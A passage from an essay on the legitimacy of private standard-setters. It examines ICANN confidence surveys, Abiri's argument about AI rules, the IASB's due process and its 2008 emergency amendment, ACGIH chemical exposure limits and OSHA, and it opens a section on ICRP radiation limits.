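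Inclusion seems to go with confidence. Insiders from poorer regions were, if anything, slightly more confident in ICANN than insiders from richer ones. Among the leaders in the separate survey, whom ICANN had not tried to involve, those in the Philippines and South Africa rated it much lower than those in the United States. Taking part may have increased people's confidence, or only people who already approved of ICANN may have joined. A survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

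Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, used the same 467 interviews to ask whether unfairness lowers confidence. Most insiders thought that some groups had more influence than others, particularly fluent English speakers and people from richer countries, and many considered this a problem. Yet of the five inequalities studied, only the one between richer and poorer countries was associated with lower confidence. Perceived inequality of language, age, gender or race made no detectable difference, even among people in the disadvantaged groups.

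Accountability was a much better predictor. Each step up in satisfaction with ICANN's accountability multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 3.6, compared with about 1.8 for each step up in satisfaction with its work for the internet's technical stability. Confidence may itself explain some of this association, because people who trust an organisation tend to judge its procedures kindly. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* also draws on these interviews, and reports that many features of the institution were associated with confidence but did not fully explain it, because personal circumstances and wider social conditions also mattered.

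### Do AI rules need a public author?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks private bodies cannot make AI rules legitimate by improving their procedures. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) deals with legitimacy in the sociological sense and argues that people recognise a power as rightful when its rules come from sources they already regard as representing them. Abiri calls this the principle of integration. A legislature or a public agency would qualify, and so might an industry code supervised by a regulator or a professional order with public duties, but a company's policy team would not.

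Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. Platforms gave billions of people new ways to speak, but still faced a crisis over who gave them the right to regulate speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by creating an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes reasoned decisions, much as a court does. Abiri accepts that such a board can make moderation less arbitrary. It can justify how Meta uses its power over public speech, but not why Meta should have that power. This resembles Steffek's complaint that good procedure can protect a technocratic body from harder questions.

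The history of social media shows that useful services can lack legitimacy, but not that moving the rules to a public venue would have solved the problem. Abiri does not test whether people accept the same AI rule more readily when a legislature adopts it, and the ICANN interviews contain some evidence against the idea. Insiders had the most confidence in the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private technical body with no formal role for states, which scored 3.14 out of 4. National governments scored 1.96 for their internet policy, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that states control, scored 1.50. These insiders were specialists who had chosen to work in a largely private system, so the general public might well answer differently. But the result shows that a venue one audience recognises may carry little weight with another, as we would expect from Black's argument.

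Geographic reach is another difficulty. Abiri concedes that a single global settlement is rarely recognized in every country, and suggests that national or municipal bodies write basic rules to which other places add their own. That could work for rules about what a chatbot may say, but it works less well for limits on epidemic risk, because a country with a strict limit would still be exposed to a model released elsewhere under a lax one.

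### What acceptance can show about desert

Abiri's article also cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that putting a policy, including online censorship, into legal form raised its perceived legitimacy even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. If legal form can make people readier to accept censorship, their acceptance does not show that the censor deserves obedience.

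The ICANN results support the same conclusion. Women at ICANN considered gender inequality a more serious problem than men did, but had no less confidence in the institution. Their confidence scores don't show whether they weighed the unfairness against ICANN's good work and reached a sensible overall judgement, or grew used to a system that disadvantages them, as theorists of hegemony following Antonio Gramsci would predict.

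People's acceptance of a private body is better evidence that it deserves to be accepted when they understand what they are accepting, could refuse without a heavy penalty, and include those who bear the risk. The available surveys meet few of these conditions. Dellmuth and colleagues measured reactions to a single sentence, and most of Jongen and Scholte's interviewees had chosen to take part in the body they were judging. A stronger test of an AI risk limit would be to give a representative group of citizens the tolerable level of risk in plain numbers, along with the arguments for a stricter and a looser one, and ask whether they would accept that level. If most refused after hearing the reasons, the body would have grounds to doubt its justification. If most agreed, their agreement would not bind the minority who refused, or people in countries where nobody had been asked.

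Acceptance also has practical value, whether or not it shows that a private body deserves to make rules. A body that cannot punish anyone depends on companies choosing to comply, and a limit that every company ignored would protect no one, however well justified it was. Raz himself held that a body needs some real power to guide behaviour before it can have legitimate authority.

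## The International Accounting Standards Board

Few private bodies have as much real power as the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a small group of specialists based in London. It writes accounting rules, now called International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which tell companies how to value what they own and owe and what to disclose to investors. *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (Becker, 2025) reports that about 160 countries use them. A rule change can alter a company's reported profit while its business stays the same, which affects its borrowing costs and, if it is a bank, whether it looks solvent.

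### How its rules become law

The board belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit corporation. The foundation's Trustees appoint the board's members, raise its money and oversee its procedures, but have no vote on the rules. The money comes from governments, regulators and companies in countries that use the standards, from the large audit firms, and from selling and licensing publications.

The IFRS Foundation (2026) sets out who sits on the board in a document on its constitution. The board has 14 seats, normally four each for Asia–Oceania, Europe and the Americas, one for Africa and one open to any region. Members need professional competence and recent experience. As a group they should include auditors, people who prepare company accounts, people who use them, academics and regulators. They vote as individuals and do not represent their countries. Employees and taxpayers have no seats,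 though accounting rules can affect wages and the cost of rescuing a bank.

The board cannot force anyone to follow its rules, so it depends on public authorities to adopt them. Since 2005 the European Union has required companies listed on its stock markets to use IFRS in their group accounts. Each new rule needs the EU's endorsement. EFRAG, an advisory body, assesses the rule, a committee of member states votes on it, the European Parliament and the Council of member governments may object, and the European Commission then adopts it as a regulation. The EU can also refuse part of a rule. In 2004 it endorsed IAS 39, the board's standard on financial instruments, only after removing some passages.

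Elsewhere, the World Bank has made some loans conditional on adoption of the standards, and some stock exchanges and banks have required them by contract. The main country that has not adopted them is the United States, whose companies follow the rules of a domestic private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, began considering IFRS for American companies in 2007 and never reached a final decision.

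### From agenda to vote

The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) lays down how the board makes a rule:

1. Agenda: at least every five years, the board asks the public what it should work on. A simple majority can then add a project.
2. Discussion paper: for a major project, the board normally publishes the problem, the options and its first views. It may skip this step if it explains why.
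3. Exposure draft: the board must publish the full text of the proposed rule with its reasons. Nine of 14 members have to approve the draft, or eight if the board has 13 or fewer.
4. Comment letters: anyone may write in, normally for at least 120 days, and the foundation posts the letters online. The board is supposed to weigh the arguments and evidence rather than count the letters.
5. Vote: the board revises the text in public meetings and considers whether the changes call for a second draft. The final rule needs the same large majority as the exposure draft, and members who vote against it must publish their reasons.

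Board members may discuss technical matters privately only in groups too small to block a vote, at most five people on a board of 14. A committee of Trustees checks that the board has followed the procedure but cannot review the accounting. The committee does not normally verify what the board tells it, reasoning that the board already works in public.

### Who takes part, and who wins

The foundation concedes in the handbook that investors, whom the standards exist to serve, can be under-represented among the people who send letters, so the board seeks their views through surveys and meetings.

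Companies have more reason to comment, but many do not. For *Assessing the IASB*, Büthe and Mattli (2008) surveyed senior finance executives at companies listed in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. They sampled 600 to 800 companies in each country, giving larger ones a higher chance of selection, and received 749 replies, a response rate of just over 20%. Among executives who knew or used IFRS, 61% of the Americans and 62% of the Europeans said their company never or rarely tried to influence a new rule that might affect it. The most common explanation, accepted by 77% of Americans and 89% of Europeans, was that commenting would change nothing. More than 90% of those with an opinion said being a large firm was important for having influence.

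Americans were much happier with the process than Europeans. Of the companies that had sent comment letters, 93% of the American ones considered the letters effective, against 51% of the European ones. Among Americans, 72% approved of the board's inclusiveness and 75% of its accountability, compared with 44% and 38% of Europeans. Yet the American companies had the least need to obey the rules, since only 18% used IFRS for any of their reporting, compared with 84% in the United Kingdom and almost all in Germany and France.

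Political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli explain influence over international rules by how well a country's own institutions fit the international body, which they call institutional complementarity. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they argue that influence goes to those who hear about a new rule early and speak with a single voice. American companies could do both in accounting because they had one strong national body, the FASB, whose structure the IASB had largely copied. European accounting was divided among national bodies with different traditions.

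The positions are reversed in standards for manufactured goods. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, which earn money by selling their own standards and share news only with their members. A European country usually has a single national body that passes information to its firms and agrees a common position. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe, 2010) reports a second survey, of five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32%. It found that 83% of European firms knew about a standard by the last stage at which firms could still alter its technical content, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms. After allowing for exports, firm size, switching costs and other differences, European firms were 11.5 percentage points less likely to be rarely or never involved.

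The reversal is the best evidence for the theory, because a country's economic power cannot easily explain why it wins in one field and loses in the other. The accounting survey fits the theory less well, since 67% of European companies had usually heard of a draft by the time it was open for comment, but only 56% of American ones had, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The comparison is not quite fair, because American companies had less reason to watch for rules they did not use. But it suggests that any American advantage came more from presenting a united position than from learning of drafts early. *The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting*, a chapter in Büthe and Mattli's book on the subject, found American firms considerably more successful than European ones when they tried to influence the rules, though this evidence is also mostly self-reported.

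### The comparison with Windows

The board became much more powerful while fewer people took part in its decisions. Botzem and Dobusch (2012) explain this in *Standardization Cycles* by comparing the board's standards with Microsoft Windows. They used published histories and 33 interviews, 26 with managers who chose software and only seven with accounting standard-setters.

In their account, wide participation gives a new standard input legitimacy, which helps its authors get it written and accepted. The standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because investors can compare more companies, or buyers can find more programs that run on the same system. That usefulness gives it output legitimacy and attracts more adopters. When the standard is revised, its success makes participation seem less urgent, so a smaller group can write the next version.

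Microsoft at first relied on its partnership with IBM, then the leading computer company, and developed Windows alone once it dominated the market. The IASB's predecessor also depended on others at first. It began in 1973 as a federation of national accountancy bodies and kept its members together by allowing many of their conflicting methods, which made its early standards too vague to be much use. From the late 1980s it removed most of the alternatives and concentrated on what investors wanted to know. A reorganisation in 2001 cut the decision-making body from more than 50 people to 14. Outsiders could comment on drafts, but Botzem and Dobusch regard this as consultation rather than participation.

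The order of events complicates the theory, because the board shrank in 2001, four years before the EU made its standards compulsory, and several English-speaking countries had demanded an independent expert board before they would adopt them. In accounting, then, the cut in participation was partly a condition of the standards' success and not only a result of it. Botzem and Dobusch also measure output legitimacy largely by how far a standard spreads, which is closer to what Mena and Palazzo call coverage. A standard can spread for reasons other than how well it works. People may stay with Windows because switching is expensive, and a government may adopt IFRS to get a loan.

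Their cycle does show who can still put pressure on a small expert board. The EU decides whether the standards become European law and can use that power to demand changes.

### One week in October 2008

Under fair-value accounting, a company records an asset at its current market price. A bank that buys a bond for €100 in order to trade it must report a €30 loss if the price falls to €70, even if it has not sold the bond. In the autumn of 2008 the prices of many securities collapsed, and banks faced large losses of this kind.

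American rules let banks move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, after which they no longer had to report every fall in price as a loss. IAS 39 did not allow this, and EU leaders complained that the difference put European banks at a disadvantage. The Trustees let the board suspend its normal procedure, and the board wrote and finished an amendment in about a week without an exposure draft, according to The Philippine Star's *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008), a briefing by the audit firm KPMG.

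The board issued the amendment on 13 October and let banks backdate the change to 1 July. If the bond in the example was worth €95 on that date, the bank could keep it on its books at €95 and leave the later fall out of its profits, unless it expected the borrower to default. Two days later the European Commission made the amendment binding law through *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1004/2008* (2008).

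In *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, the audit firm Mazars found that eleven of the twelve European banks it examined had used the amendment to reclassify assets, avoiding €13.5 billion of losses. Take-up among European banks as a whole was lower.

The amendment had a reasonable defence. It gave European banks an option that their American competitors already had, and market prices in a panic may be a poor guide to what a bond will eventually pay. IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39* records that the board discussed a staff draft already publicly available on its website. The accounting profession widely supported the move. But the board heard the banks' case without asking investors, who would find it harder to see the losses. Backdating made this worse, because banks could choose which assets to move after seeing which had fallen.

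Forvis Mazars' *IFRS newsletter* (2008) reports that the Commission, having seen how fast the board could work, then sent it a list of other matters to settle before the end of the year. In April 2009 the FASB relaxed its own rules on fair value and losses, and European finance ministers raised the same complaint about unequal treatment. The Accountant wrote that giving in would destroy the board's credibility as an independent body, while insisting on proper consultation might lead Europe to write its own version and end the hope of international standards. This time the board consulted, and in November 2009 it issued the first part of IFRS 9, its replacement for IAS 39. The EU did not endorse IFRS 9 until 2016, two years after the board had completed it.

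The episode shows that a standard-setter's own written procedures do little to protect its independence when it depends on a powerful adopter. The Trustees could have refused to suspend consultation, but the EU could then have changed the rule for its own banks, as it had in 2004. Stricter procedures would have protected the board's independence but risked losing its largest user.

The aftermath also counts against a strong reading of Schmidt's claim that bad procedure discredits everything else a body does. The board openly set aside its main safeguard under political pressure, yet its standards continued to spread. Governments that had already changed their laws and retrained their accountants had good reason to keep using the standards, whatever they thought of the board's conduct.

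### Safeguards added since

The Trustees have since tightened the rule on emergencies. The board now needs the consent of at least 75% of them to allow less than 30 days for comment, and it cannot drop the comment period altogether. It used this exception in 2020, when landlords were waiving rents during the pandemic, to give the public 14 days to comment on a change to lease accounting, and it issued the final text about three weeks later. Two weeks is long enough for a large audit firm to respond but hardly for a small investor, so the consultation that the new rule guarantees may still be unbalanced.

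The foundation also acquired a Monitoring Board of public authorities in 2009. Its founding members included the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Japan's Financial Services Agency. Regulators had called for such a body in 2007, before the worst of the crisis, but the crisis strengthened complaints that the IASB answered to nobody. The Monitoring Board approves the appointment of Trustees and questions them about their work. If all its members agree, it can refer an urgent accounting problem to the IASB. The IASB must report back, usually within 30 days, but may decline to act if it explains why. The Monitoring Board may not influence or challenge the IASB's decisions on standards.

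The Monitoring Board improved accountability, because public officials can now question the Trustees and refuse to approve new ones. It would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2008. Its members must agree unanimously, so no single authority can use it to force a change, but the EU's pressure came mainly from its power to withhold endorsement, which it still has.

### Verdict and present position

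The board has weak input legitimacy. Appointed specialists make the decisions, and the public can comment but not vote. Elected governments choose whether to adopt the standards, which gives their citizens an indirect say, but a large adopter like the EU can bargain over a rule in a way that a small country cannot.

The board's throughput legitimacy is strong in ordinary times. Few private bodies publish as much of their evidence and reasoning, or require dissenters to explain themselves. Its weaknesses are that some groups comment more than others and that its largest adopters can put pressure on it.

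The board does best on output legitimacy, mainly because its standards are widely used. Auditors and national regulators check compliance, so the board does not have to enforce the rules itself. It is less certain that the rules work well. In Büthe and Mattli's survey, 84% of American and 68% of European executives rated the quality of the standards as high, but 59% in both groups thought the costs of switching to them exceeded the benefits. These executives prepare accounts, and investors who read those accounts might judge the standards differently. Outsiders can investigate how well the rules work by comparing the profits and losses that companies report with what later happens to those companies. They could not regularly check a limit on rare catastrophes in this way.

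Procedure has changed little recently. The IFRS Foundation's consultation on revising its *Due Process Handbook*, which closed in March 2025, drew 39 comment letters, compared with 53 for the previous revision, according to a presentation on the handbook. The board still extends comment deadlines when people ask. Forvis Mazars' *IASB extends comment period on RMA project* (2026) reports that the board moved the deadline for comments on a draft about financial instruments from July to November 2026.

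The board is about to shrink again. In August 2026 the Trustees proposed a board of eight to 12 members, partly to keep it within the foundation's resources, and they expect it to have ten from 2028. Asia–Oceania, Europe and the Americas would each have two guaranteed seats instead of four. The Trustees accept that fewer countries would probably have a national on the board, but argue that its advisory groups will still supply a wide range of views. They had already decided on the reduction before the consultation, which closed on 16 November, and asked only how to carry it out. Under the proposed voting rule, seven members of a ten-member board could approve a new standard.

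## Chemical exposure limits set by ACGIH

In 1971, the United States copied into workplace law a list of chemical exposure limits from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of specialists in workplace health. Most of these legal limits have not changed since. By contrast, when the IASB revises a standard, the European Union considers the new version before it becomes European law. Despite its name, ACGIH has no formal ties to the government. Its first members were federal, state and local officials, and academics and industry consultants joined within a few years.

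Since 1946 an ACGIH committee has issued limits, now called Threshold Limit Values, on how much of a substance may be in workplace air. Most apply to the average concentration over an eight-hour shift. *Air Contaminants* (1993), a notice from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives an example. If the limit is 100 parts per million (ppm), a worker may spend two hours in air at 150 ppm, two at 75 and four at 50, because the average is 81.25 ppm.

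ACGIH defines its exposure limits as conditions under which it believes "nearly all workers" can work day after day without adverse effects. It warns, without giving figures, that a "small percentage" may feel discomfort at or below the limit and that a smaller percentage may become ill.

### How the committee sets a value

ACGIH's *TLV/BEI Development Process* describes how the organisation sets its limits. The committee first puts a substance on a public list and invites data. One or more members then review the research and draft a document that proposes a value, giving special weight to studies of people. Other members criticise the draft in private. Once the full committee accepts the draft and ACGIH's board ratifies it, ACGIH publishes it, and outsiders have three months to comment in no more than ten pages plus supporting material. If these submissions don't change the committee's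 scientific opinion, the committee can recommend the value for adoption and the board votes again. In 2023 ACGIH began holding two comment periods a year, which is expected to halve the time needed for critical substances, according to its *Compressed Schedule to TLV Development Process*.

The committee considers comments about health and exposure but not about cost or whether a factory could meet the limit. In its statement of position, ACGIH leaves those questions to governments. It also says its values are not consensus standards, because it does not seek a position that all interested parties can accept. ACGIH's *Policy Statement on the Uses of TLVs and BEIs* (1988) warned against using the values without an industrial hygienist's judgement or applying them to other populations. Many American states nevertheless derived guidelines for outdoor air from the values, although outdoor air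 also reaches children and people too ill to work. *TLVs and Air Pollution Policy* examines these guidelines.

ACGIH thus presents itself as a scientific adviser that leaves the decision to others. The line between advising and deciding was less clear in its early lists. According to *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988), the committee acknowledged in 1948 that its limits balanced health against the cost to industry. A regulator that copied those limits would also adopt the committee's view of how much protection was worth paying for.

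### From a booklet to federal law

ACGIH's values gained legal force in two steps. Federal rules for government contractors first referred to its 1968 booklet. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 then gave OSHA two years to extend existing federal standards to employers in general without a hearing or public comment. OSHA issued about 425 exposure limits this way in 1971, most of them from the contractor rules, according to the appeals court in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Justia). *Senco Products, Inc* (OSHRC), a decision by the commission that reviews OSHA's citations, notes that OSHA's first text referred to ACGIH's 1970 list instead. OSHA (2019) traces the limits now in force to the 1968 values.

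Changing a limit was much harder for OSHA than adopting one. After the two years, OSHA had to publish a proposal, take comments, hold a hearing if anyone asked for one, and support the new limit with enough evidence to survive a challenge in court. By 1988 it had completed this process for only 24 substances. ACGIH, which needed only the votes of its committee and board, kept revising its list every year.

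Toluene, a common solvent, is an example of how the two lists diverged. By 1976 ACGIH had lowered its limit from 200 to 100 ppm because people who breathed 200 ppm reacted more slowly and had slightly poorer muscular coordination. OSHA's limit was still 200 ppm in 2013, when its head, David Michaels, discussed the old limits with journalists (EHS Today, *With New Web Resources, OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't*).

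### What the companies told the committee

The newer values had problems too. Castleman and Ziem, two independent consultants in occupational health, checked ACGIH's 1986 explanations of all its chemical values for reliance on unpublished letters, reports and other communications from companies. They judged such material important in setting the values for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15, a total of 104, or more than a sixth of the list.

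Castleman and Ziem then looked for the material in the surviving committee files at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, and in replies to requests that New Jersey's health department had sent to ACGIH and 17 companies. They found written copies of far less than half of it. For zinc stearate, a powder used in rubber-making, ACGIH had cited a company's letter reporting no adverse effects over many years. The company had thrown the letter away and said that nobody had done an organised study of the workers.

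Company employees also helped write the exposure limits. The committee's minutes for 1970–1976 show that it gave Theodore Torkelson, a Dow toxicologist, the main responsibility for many Dow products, and gave a DuPont employee the same role for DuPont products. ACGIH listed these people as consultants and said they did not officially vote. But writing the draft may matter more than voting on it when unpaid members have to get through 20 or 30 substances at a meeting and rarely have time to repeat a colleague's research.

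Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, is the most troubling of the cases. In 1961, when ACGIH's limit was 500 ppm, Torkelson and colleagues reported effects in animals at 100 ppm and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee proposed 50 ppm in 1966, but company representatives told its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, that this might be too low, and Torkelson suggested waiting for more experience. The committee waited until 1971 and chose 200 ppm. In 1974, the deaths of vinyl chloride workers from a rare liver cancer became known. OSHA had first adopted the 500 ppm limit from ACGIH's 1968 list, and that year it cut its limit to 1 ppm. The industry met the new limit and soon resumed its growth.

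Castleman and Ziem's count shows that outsiders could not check the basis of many of the values, which is a serious failure of throughput for a body that claims authority from science. It does not show that the 104 values were wrong, since a company's private data may be accurate. Castleman and Ziem also used no fixed rule for deciding what was important, and they expected other reviewers to produce slightly different lists.

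### Comparing the values with the evidence

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested the limits against the studies ACGIH had cited. From the published human studies in ACGIH's 1976 explanations of its limits, they kept those that reported both the exposure and the number of people affected. They then counted how many people exposed at or below a limit had suffered the effect it was supposed to prevent. They did the same for the 1986 edition, but looked only for studies of exposures at or below the limits.

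| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| People exposed at or below the value | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| People affected | 464 (17%) | 463 (14%) |
| Correlation between exposure relative to the value and share of people affected (*r*²) | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Correlation between the value and the exposures in the studies (*r*²) | 0.26 | 0.61 |

One person in six or seven seems too many to call a small percentage. Roach and Rappaport also reread the studies of 28 substances and found that, for 21 of them, researchers had already reported adverse effects at exposures below ACGIH's limit. In one experiment, butyl alcohol irritated the eyes, nose and throat of most of the ten volunteers at 25 ppm, half ACGIH's ceiling of 50 ppm.

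Roach and Rappaport concluded from the last two rows of the table that the committee had tended to choose limits that industry already met. An *r*² of 1 means that two measures have a perfect linear relationship, and an *r*² of 0 means that they have none. The limits were more closely related to the exposures found in the studies than the amount of harm was to exposure relative to the limit.

The percentages need some caution because they combine sore throats with lung disease, and the typical group had only about ten people. Quartz dust alone accounts for 233 of the 463 people affected in the 1986 data, and without it the figure falls from 14% to about 9%. The totals also include complaints that people would have had without exposure. Some of the correlation between values and exposures would appear even if the committee had considered only health, because factories are likely to control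 the most poisonous substances most tightly.

Stokinger's own words support Roach and Rappaport's explanation, though. In 1968 he defended values derived from a decade or two of industrial experience as "realistic" and said they avoided "wasteful over-engineering". This argument about cost is hard to reconcile with a definition that mentions only health.

### Replies, reforms and lawsuits

ACGIH's defenders insisted that its values protected workers. Ernest Mastromatteo, who chaired the committee, wrote in 1988 that they were health-based recommendations drawn from published research, though they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers. Stokinger went further, saying that no serious health effects had occurred in more than 40 years where exposures stayed at or below the values. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record on asbestos. By 1964, according to Castleman and Ziem,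 nearly half of asbestos insulation workers were dying of cancer or asbestosis caused by their work, and their average exposure was of the same order as ACGIH's value. Hervey Elkins, another former chairman, also replied to the critics, but he hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants.

ACGIH changed its practices, though how much is in dispute. Rappaport (1993), in *Threshold limit values, permissible exposure limits, and feasibility*, credited it with formal procedures against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, replied that the procedures were only an understanding that members would raise possible conflicts with the chair. Members did not have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH, and the minutes stayed private. A new edition of the explanations cited only published research, but ACGIH had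 not reconsidered the values that the unpublished material had supported. Castleman and Ziem thought this hid the companies' influence without removing it.

The present rules are stricter on paper. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) has sections on conflicts of interest, voting and non-peer-reviewed research. Anyone who submits an unpublished study must now allow ACGIH to cite it and release it on request, which should prevent new limits from being based on letters that nobody can find. But ACGIH still does not disclose who drafts the explanation for each limit, so readers cannot tell whether the author has worked for the chemical's manufacturer.

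Companies also care about the values because they matter in court. A manufacturer sued by a sick worker can argue that exposures were below ACGIH's value and that it had no reason to expect harm. Castleman and Ziem call this the "TLV defense" and trace the idea to 1935, when a group of industrialists planned dust standards that would protect companies against injury suits. Companies have also objected to some values. *The Threshold Limit Values Controversy* (Karmel, 2008) discusses an industry lawsuit and the use of the values in injury claims.

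### The update that failed

In 1988 OSHA tried to replace its old limits all at once because it had concluded that updating them one by one would take decades. It proposed limits for more than 400 substances for which ACGIH's current value was new or stricter than its own. The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances. It lowered 212 limits and created 164 new ones. OSHA estimated that the changes would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

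By relying on ACGIH, OSHA passed over stricter advice from NIOSH, another government agency. *Implications of OSHA's reliance on TLVs in developing the air contaminants standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991) points out that NIOSH had told OSHA that ACGIH's values gave too little protection for 98 substances. NIOSH had recommended its own limits for 59 of these, and OSHA's new limits were up to 1,000 times higher. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommended a limit, because ACGIH had no value for them.

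Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA had too little evidence for the new limits, as did the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, because it thought the limits were too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court agreed with both about the procedure and struck down the whole rule. The court held that OSHA could deal with many substances together but had to justify each limit separately. For each substance, OSHA had to estimate the danger to workers at existing exposures, explain why it was significant, and show that the new limit would remove or substantially reduce it. For most substances, OSHA had instead summarised a few studies and then announced a limit.

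The court also objected to limits that were too lax by OSHA's own estimates. For every 1,000 people exposed over their working lives, OSHA estimated that its new limits would still allow 3.7 extra deaths from carbon tetrachloride and 40 from vinyl bromide. OSHA called both risks significant and said it had lacked the time and resources for a closer analysis.

The ruling understandably demanded good throughput from a public agency. If OSHA could adopt a private list without explaining each number, nobody affected by a limit could challenge the reasoning behind it. But the ruling brought back the 1971 limits, which OSHA had adopted without a hearing. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome "extreme". She wanted the court to keep the limits that nobody had challenged and send only the others back to OSHA. This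 would have preserved much of the improvement while still requiring OSHA to explain the disputed numbers.

OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits in March 1993, though it wrote in its notice that year that many of them were out of date and did not protect workers sufficiently. The ruling did not directly bind the 25 states and territories with their own workplace safety programmes, and some kept the 1989 limits, so workers' legal protection came to depend partly on where they worked.

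EHS Daily Advisor reports that OSHA still regards many of its limits as "outdated and inadequate". In 2013 OSHA published tables that set its limits beside stricter ones from ACGIH, NIOSH and California. For chloroform, ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills* gives OSHA's limit as 50 ppm, ACGIH's as 10 and California's as 2. Michaels said that inspectors would keep enforcing OSHA's old limits. OSHA (2014) then asked the public for better ways to manage chemical exposure within the constraints that the courts had set.

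### Who decided how much harm to accept

Better evidence could correct the scientific faults in this history. Larger studies would show more accurately how many people butyl alcohol irritates at 25 ppm, but not whether irritation in one worker out of six is acceptable, or how many workers "nearly all" leaves out. ACGIH publishes evidence on one of the three decisions inside a risk line described earlier, how much harm a substance does, but gives no figure for another, how much harm is tolerable. Those who set radiation dose limits, by contrast, have openly discussed how much risk a worker should have to bear.

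Castleman and Ziem described an exposure limit as a number that one social group, scientists, chooses for another, workers. They wanted representatives of exposed people to play a substantial part in the choice, and they pointed to Norway, where the authorities treat the review of evidence as scientific and the choice of a limit as political. In the United States, nobody clearly took responsibility for the political choice. ACGIH now says that governments must weigh cost and feasibility, but OSHA adopted ACGIH's 1968 values without holding the hearings at which it could have weighed them.

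ACGIH's input legitimacy is therefore poor. Workers have the most to lose from a bad limit, but they have no guaranteed vote on the committee, and Castleman and Ziem describe its occasional attempts to recruit a union hygienist as token. Congress gave the 1971 limits some indirect democratic backing by authorising OSHA to adopt existing standards, but Congress did not choose the individual limits, and the people exposed had no chance to comment on them.

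ACGIH had poor throughput legitimacy in the 1970s and 1980s, when employees of chemical companies drafted exposure limits for their employers' products using evidence that outsiders could not see. It has since improved by publishing its drafts with their evidence and restricting the use of secret data. Anonymous authorship and the lack of accountability to any outside body remain weaknesses.

ACGIH's output legitimacy is mixed. Its values spread across much of the industrial world and gave employers limits for hundreds of substances when the United States had no general federal rules. But many were too high to give the protection ACGIH claimed. Researchers could discover this because chemical injuries are common enough to count, although cancers may take decades to appear. ACGIH could then lower its value, as it did for toluene. OSHA's legal limit for toluene did not change, because Congress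 had let OSHA adopt the private list quickly but had provided no comparably quick way to update it.

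## Radiation dose limits set by the ICRP

Unlike ACGIH, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) gives figures for how many workers may fall ill at its limits. The ICRP is a private body that recommends limits on exposure to ionising radiation, which X-ray machines and radioactive materials give off and which can damage DNA and cause cancer. In 1990 the ICRP estimated a worker's risk of dying from such a cancer under each of four possible limits, and chose the one it considered just tolerable.

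### Who runs the ICRP and who pays for it

An international congress of radiologists founded the ICRP in 1928. It is now a charity registered in England and Wales, with its secretariat in Ottawa. The ICRP's *Governance* describes a community of about 350 unpaid experts from around 40 countries. A Main Commission of up to 13 people approves every publication.

The ICRP (2025) calls the Main Commission "a self-perpetuating board" because its members elect the next term's members. The *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2016) also limits voting membership of the charity to the Main Commission, so no outside group can vote its members out. Eight of the 13 members for 2025–2029 are from Europe, four from East Asia and one from the United States.

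The ICRP has a small budget. Its income in recent years was between about 1.0 and 1.3 million Canadian dollars, according to its annual report (ICRP 2026). From 2016 to 2020, voluntary contributions supplied 79% of its regular income and royalties supplied the rest. The contributors include governments, agencies, foundations and industry. The ICRP says it accepts their money on the understanding that donors cannot influence its programme of work or its choice of members.

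The ICRP now consults more widely than it used to. Nine people, nearly all of them past or present leaders of the ICRP and its committees, drafted the 1990 recommendations. Before issuing the next full set in 2007, the ICRP held two rounds of public consultation during eight years of discussion. It now posts drafts of all its reports online for comment, but the Main Commission still makes the decision.

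The ICRP's recommendations have no legal force of their own. United Nations agencies, led by the International Atomic Energy Agency, draw on them for the International Basic Safety Standards, and the European Union does the same for its directives. National authorities then write the binding rules. By 2005, according to an ICRP consultation draft, nearly all countries had put the 1990 dose limits into their laws. The United States had not, and its workers may still receive two and a half times the ICRP's average yearly limit. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Options to Revise Radiation Protection Regulations and Guidance* records that the agency's staff proposed closer alignment in 2008.

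### From cancer cases to a limit

The unit of dose is the sievert (Sv), which adjusts the energy a body absorbs for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. Natural sources other than radon gas give a person about 1 mSv a year.

ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, known as Publication 60, contains the reasoning behind the worker limit. The 2007 recommendations, Publication 103, updated the risk estimates and kept the limit. The derivation has five steps:

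1. Count cancers at high doses. The survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan are the most important group, and those who received higher doses developed more cancers.
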